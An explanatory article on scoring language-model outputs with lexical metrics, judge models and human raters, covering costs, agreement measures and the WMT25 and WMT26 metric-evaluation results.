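# Choosing an evaluation budget for language-model outputs: lexical metrics, judge models and human raters

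## Three ways to score a text, what each costs, and how agreement with people is measured

To evaluate a language model, people collect texts it writes and score their quality. Developers do this to decide which version of a model to keep. Researchers and companies also publish benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that outsiders can compare models. Some tasks are easy to score because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. But a translation, a summary or an answer to a medical question can be good in many wordings, and no simple check separates the good from the bad.

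There are three ways to score a language model's output. A program can count the words or letters that the output shares with a reference, which is an example of a good answer, usually written by a person. Another language model, called the judge model, can read the output and grade it. People can also read the output and rate it. Researchers usually treat human labels, the ratings or preferences that people give, as the standard, and trust the cheaper scores to the extent that they agree with those labels.

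Suppose a team is training a model to summarise clinical trials. It has ten variants, which differ in training data or settings, and it runs each on the same 1,000 trial reports, producing 10,000 summaries. At five minutes per summary, one person would need more than 800 hours to compare them all with the reports, and the team will have ten new variants next month.

### Counting shared words and letters

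Scores that count words or characters shared with a reference go by the name of lexical metrics. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation. It works with n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. The n-gram precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so an output that repeats "the" seven times gets credit for one "the" if the reference has one. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the precisions, usually for n from 1 to 4, by a brevity penalty BP:

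BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the output in words and r the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a model could score well by writing very little, since two safe words can have perfect precision. BLEU adds up the matches over the whole test set before it divides (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019, *BERTScore*). On a single sentence the product is often zero because no run of four words matches, so people who want sentence-level scores use a smoothed variant.

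For summaries, Lin, in *ROUGE*, a paper of 2004, proposed a family of scores of which ROUGE-L is among the most used. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an output of n words:

R = LCS/m, P = LCS/n, ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

R is recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, and P is precision. The constant β sets their relative weight, and they count equally when β = 1. The organisers of the early summarisation contests chose a very large β, so only recall counted. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The output "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, although each shares only one two-word sequence with the reference.

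The third metric, chrF, counts character matches in the same way, so "reduced" still gets most of the credit when the reference has "reduce". For each n from 1 to 6, it computes the share of the output's character n-grams that appear in the reference. The average of these shares is chrP, and chrR is the average share of the reference's character n-grams that appear in the output.

chrF = (1 + β²) × chrP × chrR / (β² × chrP + chrR)

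The usual setting is β = 2, which favours recall, and spaces are not counted. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used these defaults in the yearly comparison of translation metrics at WMT, the main machine translation conference (*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

Now suppose the reference summary of a trial is "The drug did not reduce mortality". One variant writes "The drug did reduce mortality", which is false. Another writes "Deaths were no lower with the medicine", which is right. Ignoring capital letters, the scores come out like this:

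| | "The drug did reduce mortality" (wrong) | "Deaths were no lower with the medicine" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram precision | 5/5 | 1/7 |
| Bigram precision | 3/4 | 0/6 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.82 | 1 |
| BLEU with one- and two-word runs | 0.71 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (β = 1) | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| chrF (β = 2) | 0.80 | 0.17 |

All three metrics score the false sentence much higher than the correct one. (With runs of up to four words and no smoothing, BLEU would give both sentences zero and so fail to distinguish them.) The example is deliberately extreme, but it combines two separate faults. Omitting "not" barely lowers the scores, because it is one word in six, and a correct rewording scores poorly. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, call the second fault a severe limitation of BLEU and chrF. Adding references helps with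 the second fault but not the first. If a second reference had been "Deaths were no lower with the drug", the correct output would have matched six words of seven.

### Scorers that run a neural network

Embedding metrics compare the meanings of words instead of looking for exact matches. BERTScore, the best-known one, runs both texts through BERT, a language model that turns each word or word piece into a vector that depends on its context. It then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The average over the reference's words gives recall (R), the average over the output's words gives precision (P), and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). Zhang and colleagues illustrate the need for it with the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places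 abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so the developers offer a rescaled version that subtracts the typical score of two random sentences, which doesn't change any rankings. Rewordings do better under this method, but the missing "not" would probably still lower the score only slightly, since every word of the false sentence also appears in the reference.

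A learned metric is trained on human ratings. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses a multilingual language model that takes in the source text, the translation and a reference, and learns to predict the score that people gave. A second version, described in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), works without the reference. The ratings come from years of translation contests, so they have already been paid for. A team that summarises clinical trials has no such ratings and would have to buy them. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2019 that learned metrics may generalise poorly to new domains, and Almaghout and colleagues still list this as a main weakness in 2026, for both unfamiliar domains and unfamiliar language pairs.

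A judge model needs only a prompt, with no training on ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for the usual formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives a single output a number, such as 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs to the same question. Either format can include a reference answer, which matters most for factual questions that the judge might get wrong. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models scored outputs from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring output in each pair counted as the judge's preference. These preferences matched human ones 67.8% of the time on average without a reference and 73.6% with one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 averaged 80.0% without a reference, so adding one closed almost half the gap between the cheap open models and the expensive GPT models.

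It also matters whether a judge scores answers separately or compares them in pairs, because judges use few distinct numbers and separate scores often tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, the separate scores tied 59.8% of the time. When the judge saw both answers together and could pick one or call a tie, ties fell to 3.9%. Its choices then captured 61.2% of the possible gain over a random pick, up from 21.1% with separate scores. Five hundred of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which makes the overall results look better, but both methods were tested on the same pairs.

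### What a score costs

The bill for one round of evaluation is a plain product:

cost = outputs per variant × variants × price per score

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 for a human judgment and $0.01 or less for a call to a judge model. At those prices, scoring the clinical-trial team's 10,000 summaries would cost $50,000 with human raters and at most $100 with a judge model. Computing 10,000 BLEU scores on a laptop costs almost nothing. A budget of $1,000 would buy 200 human judgments (20 per variant) or at least 100,000 judge scores. Physicians who check trial summaries will charge more than $5 per judgment.

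Collecting several scores per output multiplies the cost again. Using three raters for each summary triples the human bill. Saha and colleagues stress that a judge model may give the same output different scores on different calls, so a team may want to average several calls. Their paper is about how to divide the calls among outputs. If a team compares every pair of variants, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of variants. Ten variants form 45 pairs, so 1,000 reports require 45,000 comparisons, or $450. Comparing nine variants with the tenth requires only 9,000.

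The formula leaves out the expense of writing references and the time spent waiting for human ratings. For WMT25, professional translators wrote the references from scratch for 14 of 16 language pairs. A team pays for references once per test item, however many variants it scores later, so they are better value for a test set it will use for a long time than for one it will drop in a month. Lin estimated that a manual evaluation of a few quality questions on the scale of the 2003 summarisation contest would take over 3,000 hours of human effort, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Dividing the work among many raters shortens the wait, but hiring and instructing them also takes time. A team that waits two weeks for each set of ratings can use them for only a few decisions per quarter.

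The team also has to pay to check whether the judge's scores can be trusted. If three people each rate 300 summaries at $5 a rating, to compare their ratings with the judge's scores, the check costs $4,500, or 45 times the cost of running the judge for the whole round. The check stays useful as long as the judge, its prompt and the kind of output stay roughly the same, so it may look cheap when spread over a year of rounds. For a single round, it brings the cost of a judge score in this example to about 46 cents.

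### Measuring agreement

That check ends in a number for how well two lists of scores agree. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the human ratings of n outputs and y₁, …, yₙ the scores from a metric or a judge. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's correlation ρ is the same formula applied to ranks: the lowest score becomes 1, the next 2, and so on. Kendall's τ goes through all pairs of outputs and counts those that both lists put in the same order (C, for concordant) and those they put in opposite orders (D):

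τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. Without ties it equals (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.5 means that the order matches for three pairs in four.

The measures can give quite different results for the same scorer. Say people rate four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric gives them 1, 2, 10 and 3. The metric orders five of the six pairs correctly, so pairwise accuracy is 0.83 and τ is 0.67. Spearman's ρ is 0.8, but Pearson's r is only 0.44, because the single 10 pulls the points far off any line. Lavie and colleagues note that rank-based measures ignore the size of differences, while Pearson's r takes it into account but assumes a constant slope and is sensitive to outliers. A constant error affects none of the four measures. A judge that scores every summary exactly two points higher than people do correlates perfectly with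 them. That is harmless when a team is comparing variants, but very misleading when it publishes a score such as "8.5 out of 10".

Ties complicate all measures that use ranks. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that if people rate 100 outputs on a five-point scale, at least 20 must share a rating. A rank correlation then depends a good deal on how it handles ties. A common variant, τ-b, adjusts the denominator for them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses a strict form of accuracy in which a tie between two outputs counts as correct only if the reference judgment is also a tie. Accuracy figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

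### Single outputs and whole models

It also matters what the n items are. Segment-level agreement compares scores on single outputs. System-level agreement first averages the scores of each model and then asks whether the averages put the models in the order people put them in. Here are invented scores for three models, A, B and C, on four prompts:

| Prompt | People: A | People: B | People: C | Metric: A | Metric: B | Metric: C |
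|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Over the twelve single outputs the Pearson correlation is 0.12, close to nothing. Within prompts the metric orders 8 of 12 pairs correctly, where a coin would manage 6. Yet its averages match the human ones exactly and the three models come out in the right order. (Three models are few, of course. A scorer that knows nothing gets their order right one time in six.)

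Averaging works because much of a metric's error is variance, random error that raises some scores and lowers others. If a single score is typically off by 2 points, the average of 100 independent scores is off by about 2/√100 = 0.2, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.02. Bias is the error that remains no matter how many outputs one scores. If a judge gives long summaries an extra half point and variant B produces long summaries, B's average stays half a point too high at any sample size. Scoring more outputs can therefore make up for the noise in a cheap metric, and the clinical-trial team can afford to do so. The team still needs human labels to find out whether the remaining bias is the same for all its variants, because a shared bias cancels when they are compared.

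In WMT25, general-purpose language models used as judges were among the best scorers for ranking whole translation systems but did poorly on single segments, where chrF and two embedding metrics ranked highest. A team choosing among variants and a team filtering out bad outputs one by one could therefore reasonably use different scorers.

A respectable correlation over single outputs can also mislead when the outputs answer different prompts. Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. The judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the stored quality labels over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in the judge's scores (74%) and in the labels (81%) was between prompts. On some prompts all four answers were weak, and both the scores and the labels reflected that. That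 agreement doesn't help anyone pick the best of four answers, and picking by the judge's scores captured only 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. Landesberg adds that the overall correlation may still be a fair guide for comparing models over many prompts.

### When people disagree with one another

Human labels are noisy, which limits how well any score can agree with them. A rating can be written as X = T + E, where T is the average rating an output would get from a very large group of raters and E is the chance deviation of the people who happened to rate it. The reliability of the rating is the share of its variance that comes from T. A perfect scorer would output T, and its correlation with X would be the square root of the reliability, a result from classical measurement theory restated in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical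 Descriptions* (2026). With a reliability of 0.5, no scorer can be expected to exceed a correlation of 0.71. Averaging over k raters raises the reliability from ρ to kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), so using three raters per output instead of one raises it from 0.5 to 0.75 and the limit from 0.71 to 0.87.

In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of fluency ratings for second-language speakers, one trained rater had a reliability of 0.371, while the average of 80 raters had 0.979. Against that average, a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99, and the typical single rater reached 0.62. If the labels had come from only one rater, the limit for any scorer would have been √0.371, or 0.61. A correlation of 0.6 may therefore be close to the limit or well below it, depending on how many raters' scores are averaged for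 each label.

For this reason, many papers report how often people agree with each other and compare automatic methods against that figure. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which popularized judge models, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons without ties, and the humans agreed with each other on 81%. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked human annotators alongside automatic translation metrics and found that the best metrics often ranked as high as the annotators or higher.

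Elangovan and colleagues argue that noisy human labels can make a model appear to judge as well as people do. Where two people disagree, a third label picked at random cannot do worse than they did, because it agrees with either one of them or neither. They tested a Claude model on a large set of sentence pairs, each labelled by five people, where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Over all pairs, it was 0.70 among people and 0.72 between the human majority and the model's majority answer. On the 16% of pairs where people disagreed most, it was 0.04 among people and 0.37 for the model. On the 58% where all five people agreed, it was 1.00 among people and 0.83 for the model. The size of that last gap means little, because the researchers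 selected those pairs for unanimity. But 0.83 does show that the model gets a fair number of cases wrong on which all five people agreed, which is not visible in the overall figures. The overall comparison also favours the model a little, because the model is measured against a majority vote, which is steadier than the individual labels that people are measured against.

Noise in human ratings can create such illusions more easily on some tasks than on others. Almaghout and colleagues had four language models annotate translations and compared them with professional annotators. Agreement among the professionals mostly stayed below an α of 0.667, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions, though the researchers doubt that this threshold is realistic for so subjective a task. By contrast, the nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise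 correlation of 0.967 over 300 responses, so rater noise is unlikely to explain a judge's disagreement with ratings like these.

English to Egyptian Arabic was the exception in Almaghout and colleagues' data. The annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other (α above 0.90), but the models' agreement with them was negative. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety. The annotators scored these translations zero, while the models gave them high marks for accuracy despite an instruction in the prompt to score the wrong variety as zero.

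## Machine translation: automatic scorers compared with human ratings at WMT

Machine translation has the longest record of testing automatic scores against human ratings. Each year, teams submit translation systems to WMT, and professional annotators rate the output. In a second contest, teams submit automatic scorers, and the organisers measure which scorers agree best with those ratings.

The 2025 edition compared 48 scorers on 16 language pairs. Nine were baselines, including BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET. Twelve were general-purpose language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, which the organisers prompted to rate each translation without a reference or worked examples. Competing teams supplied the other 27, which ranged from fine-tuned models to elaborate prompts.

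Lavie and colleagues, who ran the contest, describe deliberately difficult test material. A model predicted from the source text alone how hard a passage would be to translate, and the hard ones went into the test set. The passages came from news, short stories, social media and video transcripts. Until 2024 a segment, the unit that people and scorers rate, was a single sentence, according to WMT (2026). In 2025 it was more like a paragraph. Each language pair had output from around 20 translation systems.

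For 14 of the language pairs, annotators used error span annotation (ESA). They marked the faulty passages in a translation and then rated it on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 "good". Two people rated each translation, but the second set of ratings arrived late, so the main results use the first. Annotators for Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean used multidimensional quality metrics (MQM) instead. Under MQM, they also classify each error, and the score is calculated from the errors, generally by deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

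The organisers had people rate only half of the inputs, the half on which the systems' translations differed most from one another in chrF. This saves money, because rating ten nearly identical translations does little to show which system is better. It also means that lexical metrics were evaluated on inputs selected with a lexical metric.

### Soft pairwise accuracy and tie-calibrated accuracy

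Plain pairwise accuracy, applied to whole systems, gives a tiny difference between two systems the same weight as a large one. If two systems are equally good, one will still get slightly higher human ratings by chance, and a scorer that ranks the other higher gets no credit for that pair.

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces this all-or-nothing comparison with a continuous one based on statistical significance, as Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain. For systems A and B, let p be the probability that A would lead by at least the observed margin if the two were equally good. It is near 0 when A is clearly better, near 1 when B is clearly better, and near 0.5 when nothing separates them. One computes p from the human ratings and again from the scorer's ratings, for every pair of systems:

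SPA = 1 − average of |p(human) − p(scorer)| over all pairs of systems

Suppose the human ratings give p = 0.02, so A is clearly better. A scorer with p = 0.03 gets 0.99 for this pair. A scorer with p = 0.45 also puts A ahead, but only barely, and gets 0.57, whereas plain pairwise accuracy would give it full credit. If the human p is 0.48 and the scorer's is 0.55, the two orders differ but both results are close to a tie, so the scorer gets 0.93 instead of 0.

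For single segments the contest uses tie-calibrated accuracy. It compares only translations of the same source passage, so a scorer gains nothing by noticing that some passages are harder than others. (That was what made the overall correlation in Landesberg's chatbot data look better than it was.) With C the number of pairs that the scorer and the annotator put in the same order, and T the number that both call a tie:

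accuracy = (C + T) / number of pairs

People often give two translations the same score, but a metric such as chrF, which produces scores like 61.37, almost never does. The organisers therefore treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold ε, and they choose the ε that gives each scorer its highest accuracy.

Suppose an annotator gives three translations 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 71.2, 70.8 and 55. Without a threshold, the metric gets two of the three pairs right. If differences of up to 1 count as ties (ε = 1), it gets all three right. But a judge model that gives all three translations 85 gets only the tied pair right, and no threshold can help because a threshold can't separate equal scores.

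### The 2025 results

These are some of the averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Scorer | Kind | Reference | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Judge model | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Judge model | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | Judge model | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | Judge model | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding metric | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
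| chrF | Lexical metric | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embedding metric | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Lexical metric | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Learned metric | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Control | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Control | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

TASER is a prompt for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, submitted in one version with the reference and one without. YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore but gives rare words more weight. The two sentinels are controls. Sentinel-src scores a translation using only its source passage, and sentinel-cand uses only the translation. Sentinel-src cannot distinguish one system from another, so its 0.509 is roughly the SPA baseline for a scorer without access to the translations.

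For ranking systems, the best judge models scored 0.06 higher than chrF, and chrF scored 0.08 higher than COMET-22. On single segments, chrF scored 0.065 higher than GPT-4.1. Averaged across the two levels, chrF, a free script from 2015, scored about the same as GPT-4.1, one of the strongest commercial models the organisers tried (0.672 and 0.669).

In the same contest three years earlier, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) scored translations of news, social-media posts, e-commerce texts and chats. They found that learned metrics agreed with people much better than BLEU, spBLEU (a variant of BLEU that works on word pieces) or chrF, and advised researchers in the paper's title to "Stop Using BLEU". On the 2025 data, however, the learned metric COMET-22 did worse than BLEU by both measures. The results still don't support going back to BLEU, because chrF is just as cheap and did slightly better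 at both levels.

### Why the lexical metrics did so well

Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and don't claim to have explained it, but they list what had changed. The texts were harder and longer, and longer segments meant fewer of them per language pair. The contest also covered many more languages, and translation quality varied much more. Any of these changes could make a learned metric less accurate, because its training data consist largely of single sentences in well-covered languages. chrF isn't trained, so it doesn't have this problem.

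The organisers also checked whether the measure of agreement, SPA, was making the lexical metrics look good. SPA's p-values require drawing many random samples of segments and computing a system score for each. To save time, SPA uses the average of the segment scores. But BLEU pools its matches over the whole test set, so long passages count for more than short ones, and the average of segment BLEUs can differ from the true system score. The same is true of chrF. Plain pairwise accuracy needs no such samples, so the organisers could use the proper system scores. BLEU went from 0.770 to 0.767, chrF went from 0.789 to 0.783, and GPT-4.1 stayed at 0.849, so averaging the segment scores does not explain the lexical metrics' good results.

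The choice of passages is a more serious concern, because it may have favored chrF. Annotators rated the passages where the systems' translations differed most in chrF. The metric would do badly where two translations share nearly all their letters but one contains a seriously wrong word, and such passages were less likely to reach the annotators. The size of this effect is unclear, because the selection compared translations with each other while the metric compares them with a reference. Having people rate a random sample of the discarded half would show how much the selection matters.

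The segment-level comparison was also uneven because chrF had a reference translation and GPT-4.1 did not. Adding a reference to TASER raised its segment-level accuracy from 0.499 to 0.549, within 0.005 of chrF, but raised its system-level score by only 0.013. Most of GPT-4.1's segment-level deficit to chrF could therefore come from the missing reference.

Claude 4's score of 0.352 is probably still due to ties. Sentinel-src gives all translations of a passage the same score, so it gets a pair right only when the annotator also tied it. Its accuracy was 0.193, which means annotators tied about 19% of pairs. A program that produced random numbers would order half of the remaining 81% correctly and score about 0.40. Claude 4, DeepSeek V3 (0.368) and Command A (0.382) all scored less than that, although they ranked whole systems at least as well as chrF. They probably gave many pairs the same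 round number, as GPT-5 did on 60% of pairs in Landesberg's data, and the threshold could not undo those ties. This is more likely than their being worse than random at telling good translations from bad ones. Missing or unreadable answers would have a similar effect to ties. GPT-4.1 was less affected, but it still finished just behind sentinel-cand, a control that is given neither the source nor the reference.

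Another of the organisers' analyses gives a very different result for the same judge models on single segments. The organisers tested how well each scorer could identify translations that annotators had rated below 10 out of 100, which they call catastrophic, using the best possible cut-off for each scorer. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that are flagged. Over the six language pairs with enough such failures, Claude 4 averaged 49%, GPT-4.1 48% and ChrF 33%. The second human annotator, treated as another scorer, reached about 58%.

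On English–Serbian, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and chrF only 17%. On English–Egyptian Arabic, almost all the automatic scorers got between 76% and 84%, while the second annotator got 98%. A rule that flags every translation would also score between 76% and 84%, because most of the output was in the wrong variety of Arabic.

Whether chrF or a judge model is better on single segments depends on the question. The judge models were better at catching the worst translations, which matters far more than ordering two decent ones for a team that wants to protect its users from very bad translations.

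The human ratings are also open to some doubt. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) paid expert linguists to re-annotate 600 English–Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. The original WMT annotators had marked only 12% of the errors that the experts marked, while a further expert marked 47%. When the researchers used the marked errors to decide which of two translations was better, the WMT annotators agreed with the experts 43% of the time, a further expert 75%, and a simple judge prompt running on GPT-5.4 57%. The 43% doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators did worse than chance, because someone who marks few errors will produce many ties. These results cover only one language pair and an especially difficult selection of its translations.

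Careful annotators also disagree with each other. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and the ten scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Noise of this size lowers every scorer's agreement with human ratings, which helps to explain why no scorer in the 2025 contest got above 0.56 on single segments. The missing references and the ties are more plausible explanations for chrF's lead over a judge model, which the noise doesn't explain.

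### Translation systems tuned on the metric

At the system level, COMET-22 fell behind chrF for a clearer reason. Many WMT teams now use a learned metric to build their systems. Some use it as the reward in training, and others use it to pick the best-scoring translation from many candidates.

Suppose a team generates 50 candidate translations of each passage and keeps the one that COMET scores highest. COMET's score is the candidate's quality plus some error, so the winner tends to have both high quality and a large positive error. Errors in both directions would have cancelled across a thousand passages without this selection, but the winners' errors are nearly all positive. Comparing the team's system with one built without COMET won't cancel this bias, because the other system doesn't share it.

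Lavie and colleagues tested for this by repeating the system-level analysis without the systems suspected of being tuned on a translation metric. They kept mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, which are very unlikely to have been tuned that way.

| Scorer | All systems | Without systems likely tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
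| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Polyic-3 | 0.607 | 0.699 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |

With the tuned systems excluded, COMET-22's agreement with human ratings rose by 0.06, while chrF's barely changed. This reduced chrF's lead over COMET-22 from 0.080 to 0.016, so the tuned systems account for about four-fifths of the original gap. Even without them, COMET-22 only matched BLEU.

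Some of the movement is noise, since fewer systems remained to compare. Command R7B, a small judge model that few teams would tune on, fell by 0.09. But nearly every learned metric in the contest rose, and noise alone would probably not explain that. Polyic-3 and two related metrics rose by 0.06 to 0.09. Their developers entered them in the 2025 contest as new variants of COMET, so the translation teams are unlikely to have tuned on them. The three metrics share COMET's design, much of its training data and apparently its mistakes, so they are not an independent check on a system trained on COMET.

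*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its ranking, which used automatic metrics, might favour systems that re-rank their candidate translations, and that the later human ranking would replace it. But the organisers used the same automatic evaluation to choose which systems' output went to the annotators. Systems tuned to the metrics therefore had a better chance of entering the data that the contest then used to test those metrics.

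Lavie and colleagues advise against comparing variants of a system with any metric that played a role in training it. Lexical metrics such as chrF were unaffected in this analysis because developers now rarely train on them, but they would have the same problem if developers did so again. A team with a limited budget can tune on one kind of scorer and test on another. For example, a team that has trained on COMET can compare its variants with chrF for free or with a judge model for a few dollars.

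### Good references and large enough differences

ChrF and BLEU agree less with human ratings when the reference translations are poor. In five language pairs of the 2025 contest, annotators ranked the professional translator's reference above every machine translation. In three others they ranked it much lower, including between 11th and 13th out of 19 for English–Chinese. ChrF's system-level agreement with human ratings was 0.152 lower in the pairs with poor references than in those with good ones, and BLEU's was 0.151 lower. The drop was 0.043 for COMET-22, which also uses the source text, and 0.030 for GPT-4.1, which used no reference.

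Lexical metrics have poor prospects in well-resourced languages, because when the best systems translate better than the person who wrote the reference, an improvement can move the output further from the reference. A team that wants to rely on chrF should therefore spend money on references and have someone check periodically whether they are still better than the model's output. chrF can't run without references. On the two language pairs that had none (English–Italian and English–Maasai), GEMBA-v2, a judge prompt run on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, ranked systems best, scoring 0.764. COMETKiwi, a learned metric that works without references, scored 0.517, about the same as guessing.

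Lavie and colleagues also worked out how big a lead has to be before it means much. For each pair of systems they compared the difference in a metric's score with the result of a significance test on the human ratings. For 80% confidence that the annotators would bear out BLEU's verdict, one system had to lead by 3.0 BLEU points. A lead of 0.87 was enough for 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU itself was statistically significant. The figures for other scorers have a similar ratio:

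| Scorer | Lead needed for a significant difference in the score | Lead needed for people to bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A developer whose new variant gains 1.5 BLEU points can be fairly sure that the gain would recur on another sample of similar text. But scoring more text with BLEU will not show whether people would prefer the new variant. Part of the gap between the two columns comes from noise in the human ratings, which makes small differences hard to confirm, and the rest comes from the metric's own bias. The figures are averages over 14 language pairs, and the organisers insist that they are an aid to intuition and no substitute for significance tests or human evaluation.

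### The 2026 results

For its next edition, WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs and asked teams that could not cover them all to prioritise eight. Annotators now saw three translations of the same passage side by side and scored them together, a protocol called contrastive ESA. For references, the organisers used machine translations that people had corrected, or ones that a program had generated and selected, instead of having translators write them from scratch.

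The measure of segment-level agreement changed too. Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which DiIanni and Deutsch, in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*, introduced, is a Pearson correlation between differences. For two translations of the same passage, let Δh be the difference between their human ratings and Δs the difference between the scorer's. Then, over all such pairs,

PDP = Σ(Δh × Δs) / √(Σ Δh² × Σ Δs²)

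Suppose people rate three translations of a passage 90, 88 and 20, and a scorer gives them 80, 85 and 10. The scorer has the top two in the wrong order, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.67. Its PDP is 0.996, because the mistake concerns a difference of two points and the scorer gets the two large differences right. Nor does PDP have any special penalty for ties. A judge model that gives the same score to translations rated 90 and 88 loses almost nothing. (The 2026 version is "screen-based", which presumably means that it pairs only translations that an annotator saw together.)

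*Hy-MT3*, the Hunyuan team's report on its own translation models, reprints part of the main results for the eight priority pairs:

| Scorer | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |

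In 2026 the lexical metrics lost their lead on single segments. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, both working without references, were far ahead of chrF, and COMET-22 was slightly ahead of it. The judge models were newer, but the organisers had also changed the measure, the labels, the references and the set of languages, so one can't conclude that judge models improved by that much in a year. Those other changes can alter the gap between two metrics on their own. BERTScore was level with chrF on single segments in 2025 and 0.105 behind it in 2026, although neither metric had changed. Evaluating the 2025 scorers with PDP, or the 2026 scorers with tie-calibrated accuracy, would show how much of the reversal comes from the measure.

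PDP seems the better guide for most practical purposes, because few users care which of two nearly equal translations comes first. PDP gives most weight to large differences, such as those caused by catastrophic translations, and in 2025 the judge models were already better than chrF at spotting these. The reversal is therefore less abrupt than it looks in the two tables.

At the system level, the best judge models led and chrF came in ahead of COMET-22, as in 2025. ChrF was only 0.034 behind the leader, even though the references were corrected machine output or fully automatic. Nearly every scorer's SPA was higher on the 2026 data, so the 0.890 is not an improvement on the previous year's 0.789. For a team that compares whole systems every day and has usable references, the 0.034 gap is a small loss of agreement with human ratings in exchange for a free metric.

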